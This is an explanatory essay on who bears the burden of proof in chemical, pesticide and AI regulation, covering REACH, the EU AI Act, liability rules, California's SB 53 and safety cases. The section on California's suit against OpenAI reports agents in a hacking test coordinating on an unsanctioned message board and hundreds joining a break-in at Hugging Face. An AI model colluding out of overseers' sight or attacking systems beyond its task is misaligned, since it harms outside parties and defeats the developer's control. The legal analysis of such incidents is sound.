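*Fact or Fiction?* (Paulini, 2020) describes how the EU approves pesticides under Regulation 1107/2009. A company applies to one member state to have an active substance approved, and has to show that neither the substance nor its residues harm human or animal health and that the substance has no unacceptable effect on the environment. The member state drafts an assessment, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives its scientific conclusions, and the Commission drafts a decision on which the member states vote. National authorities then decide whether to authorise each finished product. A company that can't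 show safety normally doesn't get approval, although the EU can approve a substance for a limited period if farmers have no other means of controlling a serious danger to plants.

REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, covers far more substances and divides the burden of proof more finely. ClientEarth's *Approaches to Precaution* (2020) cites it as a law based on precaution. Article 5 of REACH is titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data, with more data required for larger quantities. The agency checks every file for completeness but examines the content of only some. Once a company has registered a substance, it can sell it, and an authority that wants an EU-wide restriction must show an unacceptable risk. For certain very hazardous substances, the burden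 returns to companies, which must apply for permission to use them.

| Procedure | Who supplies the data | Who must persuade whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace limits since 1980 | Mostly OSHA, which can require employers to monitor | OSHA must show a significant risk | The old limit stays |
| REACH registration | The company | Nobody, if the file is complete | The company can sell the substance |
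| REACH restriction | Companies and authorities | Authorities must show an unacceptable risk | Sales continue |
| REACH authorisation | The company | The company must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists | The use is not allowed |
| EU pesticide approval | The company | The company must show that the substance is safe | Normally no approval |

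"No data, no market" is therefore mainly a rule about the burden of production. It keeps regulators from facing thousands of suspect substances with few studies, as OSHA did, but it doesn't make a company prove that an ordinary chemical is safe.

### Approval or wording?

The comparison suggests an objection to the argument about framing, which is that approval requirements, rather than wording, determine who bears the burden of proof. EU pesticide law shifted the burden to companies by requiring approval before sale. REACH authorisation is written largely in terms of risk, and companies still bear the burden. If OSHA's statute had required employers to get a permit before exposing anyone to benzene, employers would have had to show that the exposure posed no "significant risk". On this view, a legislator who cares about enforcement should focus on approval requirements rather than wording.

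The objection is right that risk framing doesn't help sellers everywhere, and it is consistent with what many lawyers think about precaution. Bourguignon's paper for the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that most experts do not believe the precautionary principle itself calls for reversing the burden of proof. *The precautionary principle and the burden and standard of proof* discusses the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argues that the principle has lowered the standard of proof for protective measures without shifting the burden.

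But permit cases can also depend on the wording. Under the EU's Habitats Directive, an authority may allow a project that could affect a protected nature site only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that the site will be unharmed. The Court of Justice established this test in the *Waddenzee* case of 2004 and later ruled that assessments must not have gaps. Opponents can therefore win by raising a relevant doubt about the assessment.

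By contrast, neighbours of Dutch livestock farms lost when they invoked the precautionary principle to challenge permits for larger farms because they feared diseases such as Q fever. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted that many questions about the health risks needed more research, but it upheld the permits because there was no binding rule for assessing those risks and the neighbours hadn't produced new and generally accepted science. *The precautionary principle and the burden and standard of proof* criticises these rulings for demanding more than residents could realistically supply.

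Challengers in both the nature cases and the farm cases opposed projects that needed permits, and both relied on precaution. Only the nature cases had a legal test that counted doubt against the project. A requirement for approval before sale usually determines who has to supply evidence at the start. Once an authority has granted approval, opponents have to seek a change, and the wording of the test determines how much doubt they need to raise.

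Wording can also shift the burden when no approval is needed. Suppose the law lets a regulator stop sales of the battery for as long as tests have not ruled out a fire rate above one in 10,000. After 3,000 charges without a fire, the regulator could still stop sales, because 3,000 is too few to rule out that rate. It would formally bear the burden of proof, but would only have to show that the company's evidence was insufficient. OSHA's presumption about carcinogens worked similarly, and the justices rejected it because they thought Congress had not authorised it. The objection therefore defeats the claim that risk framing always favours sellers, but not the narrower claim that it usually does so without an approval requirement or an explicit rule on the burden.

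### When applicants supply the evidence

Putting the burden of proof on companies has a drawback, because they also choose how to collect the data. If the battery's true fire rate were one in 1,000 charges, a run of 3,000 charges would have only about a 5% chance of producing no fires. But a company that made ten such runs would have about a 40% chance of at least one run without a fire, and could mislead the regulator by submitting only that one.

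The best-known legal challenge of this kind began when protesters damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller in a French shop. At their criminal trial, they argued that they were warning the public. The court in Foix asked the Court of Justice whether the pesticide regulation was compatible with the precautionary principle. Among other things, the Foix court doubted whether companies can test their own products impartially, and whether the rules properly cover mixtures of substances and the long-term toxicity of finished products.

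The Court of Justice upheld the pesticide regulation in *Blaise* (2019). It held that mentioning precaution in the text was not enough to comply with the principle. Legislation also had to give authorities enough information to assess the risks adequately, and the Court found that the regulation did. The judges reasoned that the applicant's duty to supply studies followed from its duty to prove safety, because otherwise the authorities would have to presume that a substance was harmless. They also listed safeguards against bias. Companies must use recognised methods and submit the peer-reviewed literature of the previous ten years, and authorities must not automatically give the most weight to a company's own studies. The judges added that a company could not meet its burden of proof with cursory tests of long-term toxicity.

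Paulini mainly criticises the judges for not considering problems that had arisen in practice. They set the standard that authorities must have sufficient information, then checked only whether the rules were adequate in general. A special committee of the European Parliament had just concluded that the EU's system was among the strictest in the world but that both the regulation and its implementation needed improvement. The judges' answer on long-term toxicity illustrates the problem, because the burden of proof requires companies to submit adequate tests but doesn't guarantee that authorities always insist on them.

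The judges had some reason for their approach, because the French court had asked whether the regulation was valid, and careless enforcement doesn't make a law invalid. They also looked only for a "manifest error" by the legislators, a standard that leaves most doubts for them to resolve. As a result, the protesters, who wanted to change the status quo, had to show that the system was plainly defective, and uncertainty about whether it worked favoured keeping it.

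The EU addressed part of the problem through Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 2021. A citizens' initiative had called for public authorities to commission the safety studies and for the studies to be published. Under the regulation, EFSA publishes the studies that support applications, so outsiders can check more of the companies' work, but companies still design most of the experiments. Companies must notify EFSA when they commission a study, which should make it harder to run ten tests and report one. In exceptional cases of serious controversy, the Commission can also ask EFSA to commission studies to verify the evidence. Two critics whom Paulini cites, Arcuri and Hendlin, call the regulation a first step that falls short of what the citizens requested.

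## Burden of proof in AI law

The EU's AI Act has no single rule on who bears the burden of proof. For the most powerful general-purpose models, it presumes that the heavier duties apply and lets the provider argue otherwise. For hiring software and other sensitive uses, the provider can conclude that the duties don't apply, and an authority that disagrees has to show that they do. Injured people and American attorneys general mostly have to prove their claims, as plaintiffs ordinarily do.

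| Question | Who has to show what | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Does a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry systemic risk? | The provider has to show the European Commission that it doesn't | The model counts as one with systemic risk |
| Does a model below that threshold carry systemic risk? | The Commission has to show that it meets the Act's criteria | The model stays outside the category |
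| Is a system for a listed use really high-risk? | The provider records why it isn't, and a national authority has to find that it is | The provider's view stands |
| Does a high-risk system meet the requirements? | The provider has to document that it does, and an authority has to establish a breach | The system stays on sale if the documents are adequate |
| Did a defective AI product injure someone in the EU? | The injured person has to convince a court, with help from presumptions | The injured person loses unless a presumption applies |
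| Did a developer break California's SB 53? | The attorney general has to convince a court that it did | No penalty |

### Models above the computing threshold

Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The July 2026 amendment did not change this article or Article 52, which sets out the procedure.

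A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the systemic-risk threshold or of learning that it will. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model is still classified as having systemic risk.

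The Act presumes that a model over the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, but the provider has to disprove systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page connects the two, since under the recital a model over the threshold "should be presumed" to be one with systemic risk. The provider's chances depend on which of the two it contests. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a company that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a mediocre model can show with ordinary benchmarks that it is far behind the leaders. That also rules out systemic risk, which has to come from high-impact capabilities. A company with a leading model would have to show that it won't cause a disaster, and no realistic number of clean tests can rule out a rare accident.

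The timing makes this burden harder to meet. Providers must submit their arguments with the notification, and the recital notes that they plan their computing long before training. A company that already knows it will cross the threshold may therefore have to notify before it has a finished model to test, and could then argue only from smaller models and forecasts.

The Commission rejects a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider was not able to demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. Because of the "and", a provider might claim that well-substantiated arguments are enough even if they are not conclusive. But under Article 51, a model that meets the condition "shall be classified" as one with systemic risk, so a court would probably treat classification as the default.

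Below the threshold, the Commission must justify a designation using criteria in an annex, such as the model's size, training data and autonomy. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Once it designates a model, the burden moves to the provider, which must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, so a better argument about old evidence isn't enough. Even then, the Commission "may" reassess but doesn't have to.

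A provider that fails to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risks can still release it, but has to assess and reduce those risks. Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, a provider that follows neither the Code of Practice nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Such a provider bears the burden of production, but the Commission still has to establish a breach before it can impose a fine. In competition cases, EU courts give a company the benefit of any remaining doubt about an infringement, and they would probably do the same here because the fines are similarly heavy.

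### Listed uses that the provider considers low-risk

In the European Commission's 2021 proposal, every system on the Annex III list of sensitive uses was high-risk. Smuha (2025), in *The European Union's AI Act*, writes that national governments proposed in December 2022 to let providers assess whether their own listed systems were high-risk, and that the European Parliament kept the idea.

Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Although this standard refers to risk, the exemption applies where the system meets any one of four conditions about its task. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human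 review, or prepare for an assessment. A provider can apparently meet these conditions without estimating how often its system fails.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. Software that scores job applicants on their likely performance is therefore high-risk even if its provider disagrees. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify for the exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task.

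The provider must document its assessment that the system is not high-risk before the system goes on sale and enter the system in an EU database, but no authority has to approve the assessment. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*, a national authority evaluates the classification if it has "sufficient reason" to consider the system high-risk. If the authority finds that it is, the provider must bring it into compliance. If the authority can't tell, it makes no finding and the provider's classification stands. A provider can be fined if it doesn't bring the system into compliance, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. The second ground requires evidence of purpose, so a provider that made an honest mistake and fixes it in time should escape a fine under this article.

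Smuha's chapter argues that provisions like this one delegate critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight. The criticism is fair about who prevails when the evidence is evenly balanced. It is weaker on access to evidence, because Article 6(4) requires the provider to hand over its assessment whenever a national authority asks, even if the authority has no prior suspicion. An authority with enough staff could review these assessments routinely, but it is not yet known whether any will, since the duties for listed uses start only in December 2027.

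The original AI Act required providers to enter in the database both the condition they relied on and a short summary of their grounds, according to the unofficial copy on SpringLex. In July 2026 the European Union removed the summary, along with the list of countries where the system is on sale, to reduce paperwork. Outsiders such as rejected job applicants, journalists and rival companies will see that a provider claims its system performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. They could have been an easy source of the "sufficient reason" that an authority needs before it evaluates a system.

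The Commission has tried to limit abuse through guidance. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) contain sections on self-assessment and circumvention. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) reports that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if it presents the product in a way that promotes them. An authority could then use the provider's advertising as evidence, which is easier to obtain than evidence of harm.

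### Proving that a high-risk system complies

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* page defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For every listed use except biometrics, the provider carries out this assessment itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* page, the procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", an independent organisation that a government has approved to test products. The provider checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, confirms that it developed the system as documented, and signs a declaration.

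Harmonised standards affect both the burden of proof and whether a provider needs an outside check. A provider of biometric systems can avoid assessment by a notified body if it has fully applied the relevant standards. The July 2026 amendment contains a similar rule for regulated products such as lifts and toys. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside testing by following standards. A manufacturer that adds AI keeps that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

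A system that meets a standard benefits from the presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. Suppose a standard for hiring software specifies how to test for bias between men and women but does not cover age. If a provider's software passes the test, the presumption protects the provider against a complaint about sex bias unless an authority shows that the system fails the legal requirement anyway. The presumption does not help the provider if the authority suspects that the software unfairly rejects older applicants. In practice, the people who write standards therefore decide which requirements the presumption covers.

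The July 2026 amendment goes further on cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Lawyers usually read "deemed", unlike "presumed", as ruling out contrary proof, so an authority would have to dispute whether the system met those conditions.

Under Article 16, a provider must demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Inadequate documentation is itself a breach, even if the system works perfectly. But if the documentation is complete and the system may still discriminate, the authority has to find non-compliance, and doubt favours the provider. The same holds for systems that the AI Office supervises directly. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office must close the case by a formal decision if it determines that there are no grounds for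 finding a breach.

### Claims by injured people

Someone harmed by an AI system can also sue, but normally has to prove what went wrong inside a product that only its maker understands. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier in fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. They would also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the system's output if the claimant proved that the breach occurred, that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

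The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, remains in force. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Products already on sale by then stay under the 1985 directive, although the new directive's recitals treat a substantial software update as a new release.

Suppose an AI app recommends an insulin dose and the patient ends up in hospital. The patient doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, only that the app was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive helps in stages:

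1. If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the app's logs and test results.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the app was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or malfunctioned obviously in normal use.
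3. If the logs arrive but nobody can explain why the model chose that dose, the patient may face "excessive difficulties" because of technical complexity. The court must then presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The third mainly lowers the standard of proof, and how much it helps claimants depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that it is likely makes a claimant's task much easier. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption may change little there.

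Unless national law has removed the defence, the directive also lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made it impossible to discover the defect. Proving that it did not know about the defect is not enough. If the defence succeeds, the injured person bears the loss.

The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination. The withdrawn proposal would have been more useful to an applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software. Under EU equality law, once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, but those facts are difficult to obtain. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone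 else, though a refusal to provide any information could count against the employer.

### What an American attorney general must prove

California's SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for probability. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

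Under SB 53, the attorney general rarely needs to prove that a catastrophic risk exists. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. It can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't publish these documents, makes a materially misleading statement about the risk, reports an incident late or breaks its own framework. The attorney general has to prove one of these failures on the ordinary civil standard. If the developer has done everything it wrote down, there is no violation, even if the model is dangerous. SB 53 shifts the burden to developers only in whistleblower cases. If a whistleblower shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

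In early 2026, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge to adopt the stricter reading, so a company has a reason to write its framework loosely.

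The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sued over the danger itself but would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, much like the burden OSHA faced with benzene. After negotiations with the governor, lawmakers removed the ban and moved the text close to California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The attorney general now has an easier case to prove but can't use the law to stop a release just because the model is too dangerous.

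Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. An audit doesn't shift the burden of proof to the developer, but an attorney general could use a critical report as evidence that would otherwise take months to gather. A clean report would be evidence for the developer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

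Foreseeable harm is not illegal in itself, so the allegation must be tied to a law, and several would fit. When California attorney general Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, he said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). During OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Bonta had also signed a binding agreement with the company that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

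The legal basis of the state's claim would determine how much it has to prove about foreseeability. A claim that OpenAI broke the agreement, or its own SB 53 framework, would depend on what the company promised and what it did. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state could use it to penalise a breach of another statute. In a negligence claim, foreseeability helps decide whether the company owed a duty of care and whether its conduct legally caused the harm.

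California's courts treat an accident as foreseeable if its general kind was foreseeable, even if the exact event was not. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a drunk driver hit a telephone booth beside a busy road while a jammed door trapped a man inside. The phone company argued that it could not have foreseen the accident. The California Supreme Court sent the question to a jury, because a car had hit a booth at the same spot before. Nobody had to calculate how often cars hit telephone booths. A claimant therefore has less to prove under this test than under a law that requires an estimate of risk, but the test doesn't cover harms that nobody could have imagined.

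At the start of a case, a judge normally assumes that the state's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The complaint needs to allege facts that should have warned OpenAI, because the word "foreseeable" alone is not enough. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI could argue that nobody expected this kind of cooperation. Under the reasoning in *Bigbee*, the state could answer that the general danger was that agents in a test of hacking skills would hack something outside the test, and that the message board was only the way this happened. At trial, the state would also have to show that better safeguards would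 probably have prevented the attack.

OpenAI holds much of the evidence, as it would in an EU case. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states asking the company for information about the breach. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT relies on a different kind of claim. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the suit alleges product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and accuses OpenAI of knowing the product was harmful. Actual knowledge is harder to prove than foreseeability, unless the company's internal messages reveal it.

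### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore law has required them since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The operator has to identify the major hazards and explain how it controls them, and an installation cannot operate until the regulator has accepted the case. The operator has to fill any gap in the argument, and the regulator doesn't have to calculate the probability of an explosion.

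A developer could build a safety case around the three weeks of failed virus tests. The developer would claim that the model can't help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, attach the test records, and state the assumption connecting the two, which is that users won't find methods the testers missed. A reviewer may reject the case because that assumption is weak, even without evidence that the model is dangerous. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes other arguments for models that do have dangerous abilities, such as showing that outside controls would stop any misuse.

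Critics object that a company that writes and judges its own safety case takes over the work of gathering evidence but not the burden of proof. They are right about the burden of persuasion, because someone who wants to stop the release still has to show that the model is unsafe or that the company broke a rule, and a weak safety case doesn't prove either. Flaws in a self-written case can also go unnoticed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

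A safety case has some legal value even when the company writes it. Under SB 53, a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty, and it is easier to check a specific claim about testing than to prove a danger from scratch. A company can also hardly call a hazard unforeseeable if its own safety case listed it. This helps a state in California's position, but it gives companies a reason to list fewer hazards.

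The law would shift the burden of persuasion to developers only if it let a regulator refuse a release because the developer's safety case is inadequate, or made an inadequate case a violation in itself. The EU comes closest to the second option, because Article 55(2) of the AI Act requires providers that don't follow the Code of Practice to show that their alternative methods are adequate. But these providers can release a model before the Commission has judged whether those methods are adequate.

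## Acceptable risk and harms that are hard to measure

A safety case is an argument that a model is safe enough, so somebody has to decide how safe is enough. Any duty to reduce risk raises the same problem. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects about 1,000 of 50,000 applicants a year, and a law requires only that its provider "reduce" that risk. A provider that cuts wrongful rejections to 999 has obeyed the law, and one that cuts them to ten could still do more. An authority can prove a breach only if it can name a level the provider should have reached or a measure it should have taken. Residual risk is the risk that remains after a provider has taken its safety measures, and acceptable risk is the amount that a rule or an official allows to remain.

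### Four rules for one hiring tool

Suppose there are four ways to improve the hiring tool, each added to the ones before it.

| Step | Extra cost per year | Wrongful rejections left | Cost per rejection avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the tool on better data | €50,000 | 600 | €125 |
| Have a recruiter recheck borderline rejections | €300,000 | 300 | €1,000 |
| Have a recruiter read every rejected CV | €900,000 | 100 | €4,500 |
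| Have two recruiters review every application in depth | €4 million | 60 | €100,000 |

With a fixed numerical limit, the provider knows in advance how many errors may remain. If the limit is 1.5% of applicants, or 750 a year, the provider can stop after retraining the tool. Dutch planning law sets such a limit near hazardous plants, where the yearly chance that an accident kills someone living at a given spot generally may not exceed one in a million.

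Under a cost-benefit rule, the provider takes every step whose benefit is worth at least its cost. This requires putting a monetary value on a wrongful rejection. If that value is €2,000, the provider has to take the first two steps, and 300 wrongful rejections remain.

British safety law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next step is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If "grossly" means more than three times the benefit, the provider has to spend up to €6,000 per wrongful rejection avoided. This would require a recruiter to read every rejected CV, and 100 wrongful rejections would remain.

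The phrase "as far as possible" makes no allowance for cost, so the provider has to take all four steps. That leaves 60 wrongful rejections, and a strict authority could then ask for a third recruiter.

The order of strictness depends on the numbers. A limit of 0.1%, or 50 applicants a year, would keep the tool off the market, because even taking all four steps wouldn't meet it. At €5,000 per wrongful rejection, cost-benefit analysis and ALARP would both require the first three steps. Whoever chooses the limit or the price therefore decides much of what the regulation requires.

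### Article 9 and "as far as possible"

Article 9 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, check data collected after the sale for further risks, and take measures against the risks it finds. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who makes that judgment, and in practice the provider makes it first.

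The Commission's 2021 proposal also required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this was unworkable, mainly because of experience with medical devices. EU law on devices uses the same phrase but adds that reducing a risk must not worsen the balance between benefit and risk. The AI proposal left out that qualification.

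In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standards body then clarified that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce every risk without "room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop. Some consultants told their clients to keep cost-benefit analyses in a separate document.

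Certifiers eventually accepted state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same to happen with AI, and feared that "state of the art" would come to mean whatever large technology companies do. The standard would then fall whenever those companies took more risk. Google, for example, had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts to compete with OpenAI.

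Some commentators preferred wording based on reasonableness, such as that in the European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act, and suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise. They did not want costs and risks to count equally. Under some versions of ALARP, the greater the risk, the more disproportionate the cost of a measure has to be before a company can refuse it. They thought this suited AI, whose worst harms are improbable but very severe.

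The negotiators took something from each draft.

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
| Residual risk | "Judged acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Outside experts and affected people | Not in the article | In the article, when relevant | Only in a recital, when relevant |
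| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not in the article | In the article | Not in the article |

The final text narrows the dispute by avoiding a phrase that the Commission had interpreted literally for years, but it doesn't clearly let providers consider cost. Retraining a model may be technically feasible even if it costs €50 million. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that Parliament's phrase would be practicable only if other provisions softened it, and negotiators removed some of those provisions. A provider can still argue that Article 9 requires only "appropriate and targeted" measures and an "appropriate balance" in applying them, and can rely on the general EU principle of proportionality.

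The strict wording applies to design and development, so it covers retraining the hiring tool. Checks by recruiters fall under a weaker clause, which requires control measures "where appropriate" for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. An authority would have a strong case against a provider that refused to spend €50,000 on retraining and a weaker one against a provider that didn't arrange for someone to read every rejected CV.

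Article 9(3), which comes from the national governments' draft, limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or technical information. Taken literally, this means the acceptability test would not cover dangers that nobody can fix, although these are the most likely to justify keeping a product off the market. The gap may be small in practice, because a provider can reduce most risks at least slightly by warning the customer.

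Article 9(8) is more useful to an authority because it requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A provider that sets no threshold, or sets one after seeing the results, has broken the rule however well its system performs. But the Act doesn't set the thresholds itself, so the provider of a hiring tool could set its limit for wrongful rejections at 5% and pass with 2%. The authority would then have to argue that 5% was inappropriate for that purpose.

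### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have even more freedom to set their own limits. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, providers write a safety framework describing how they will decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. They have to define risk tiers mainly by what a model can do. In an early template, METR described an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and gave the example of a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own.

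Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The provider has to justify the tiers, describe the safeguards each would require, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. Tiers are mandatory for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, a provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A provider may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

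That decision must include a safety margin for improvements in the model's abilities after testing, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that users might get around. Suppose a provider sets a tier at the point where 20% of beginners complete a key step in growing a virus with the model's help, and 12% succeed in a trial. The testers think that better prompts could raise the result by half, to 18%, and that later improvements could raise it by another three tenths, to about 23%. The provider then has to treat the model as having reached the tier, whereas a margin of only a tenth would give a figure of about 13% and keep the model below it.

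The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the provider's task as quantifying this margin, but the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and doesn't prescribe a size. Still, the margin is one of the clearer examples of how EU rules on AI frame uncertainty, because a provider that knows less about its model should leave more room for error. The Code also mentions the precautionary principle for systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data, but only in a recital to a voluntary document.

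Providers must confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Office doesn't have to approve the framework, but it can object that the provider left out a justification, chose a tier that nobody can measure, ignored a known weakness in its tests when setting the margin, or released a model that failed the provider's own criteria. It can also object that the framework doesn't meet the Code's requirement to be state of the art.

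The Office would find it harder to object that a tier is too high, because there is no official figure to compare it with. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Office could still argue that the provider broke its legal duty to reduce systemic risks, but it would then have to defend its own view of how much risk is acceptable. As with published frameworks in California, vague criteria give the authorities less to use against the provider that wrote them.

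### Harms without an agreed unit

Tiers and thresholds require something to measure, and discrimination has too many possible measures. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 50 of the men and 20 of the women hold. The hiring tool passes 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, regardless of sex. It therefore passes 50 men (45 qualified and 5 unqualified) and 26 women (18 qualified and 8 unqualified).

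The tool makes errors at the same rate for both sexes, so by that measure it is fair. But women pass about half as often as men, well below the four-fifths ratio that American regulators use as a warning sign of discrimination. The provider could equalise the pass rates only by letting the error rates differ between men and women. Article 9(8) requires a metric but lets the provider choose it, and here that choice decides whether the tool passes.

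Loss of autonomy can be measured only by poor proxies, such as hours of use. Someone may talk to a chatbot for three hours a day because it manipulates them or because they enjoy it, and the number of hours is the same in both cases. Damage to democracy is difficult to score even with good data. If AI-written messages changed one vote in 10,000 among ten million voters, those 1,000 votes could decide a close election or make no difference to the result. Either way, the count would leave out any loss of trust in the vote.

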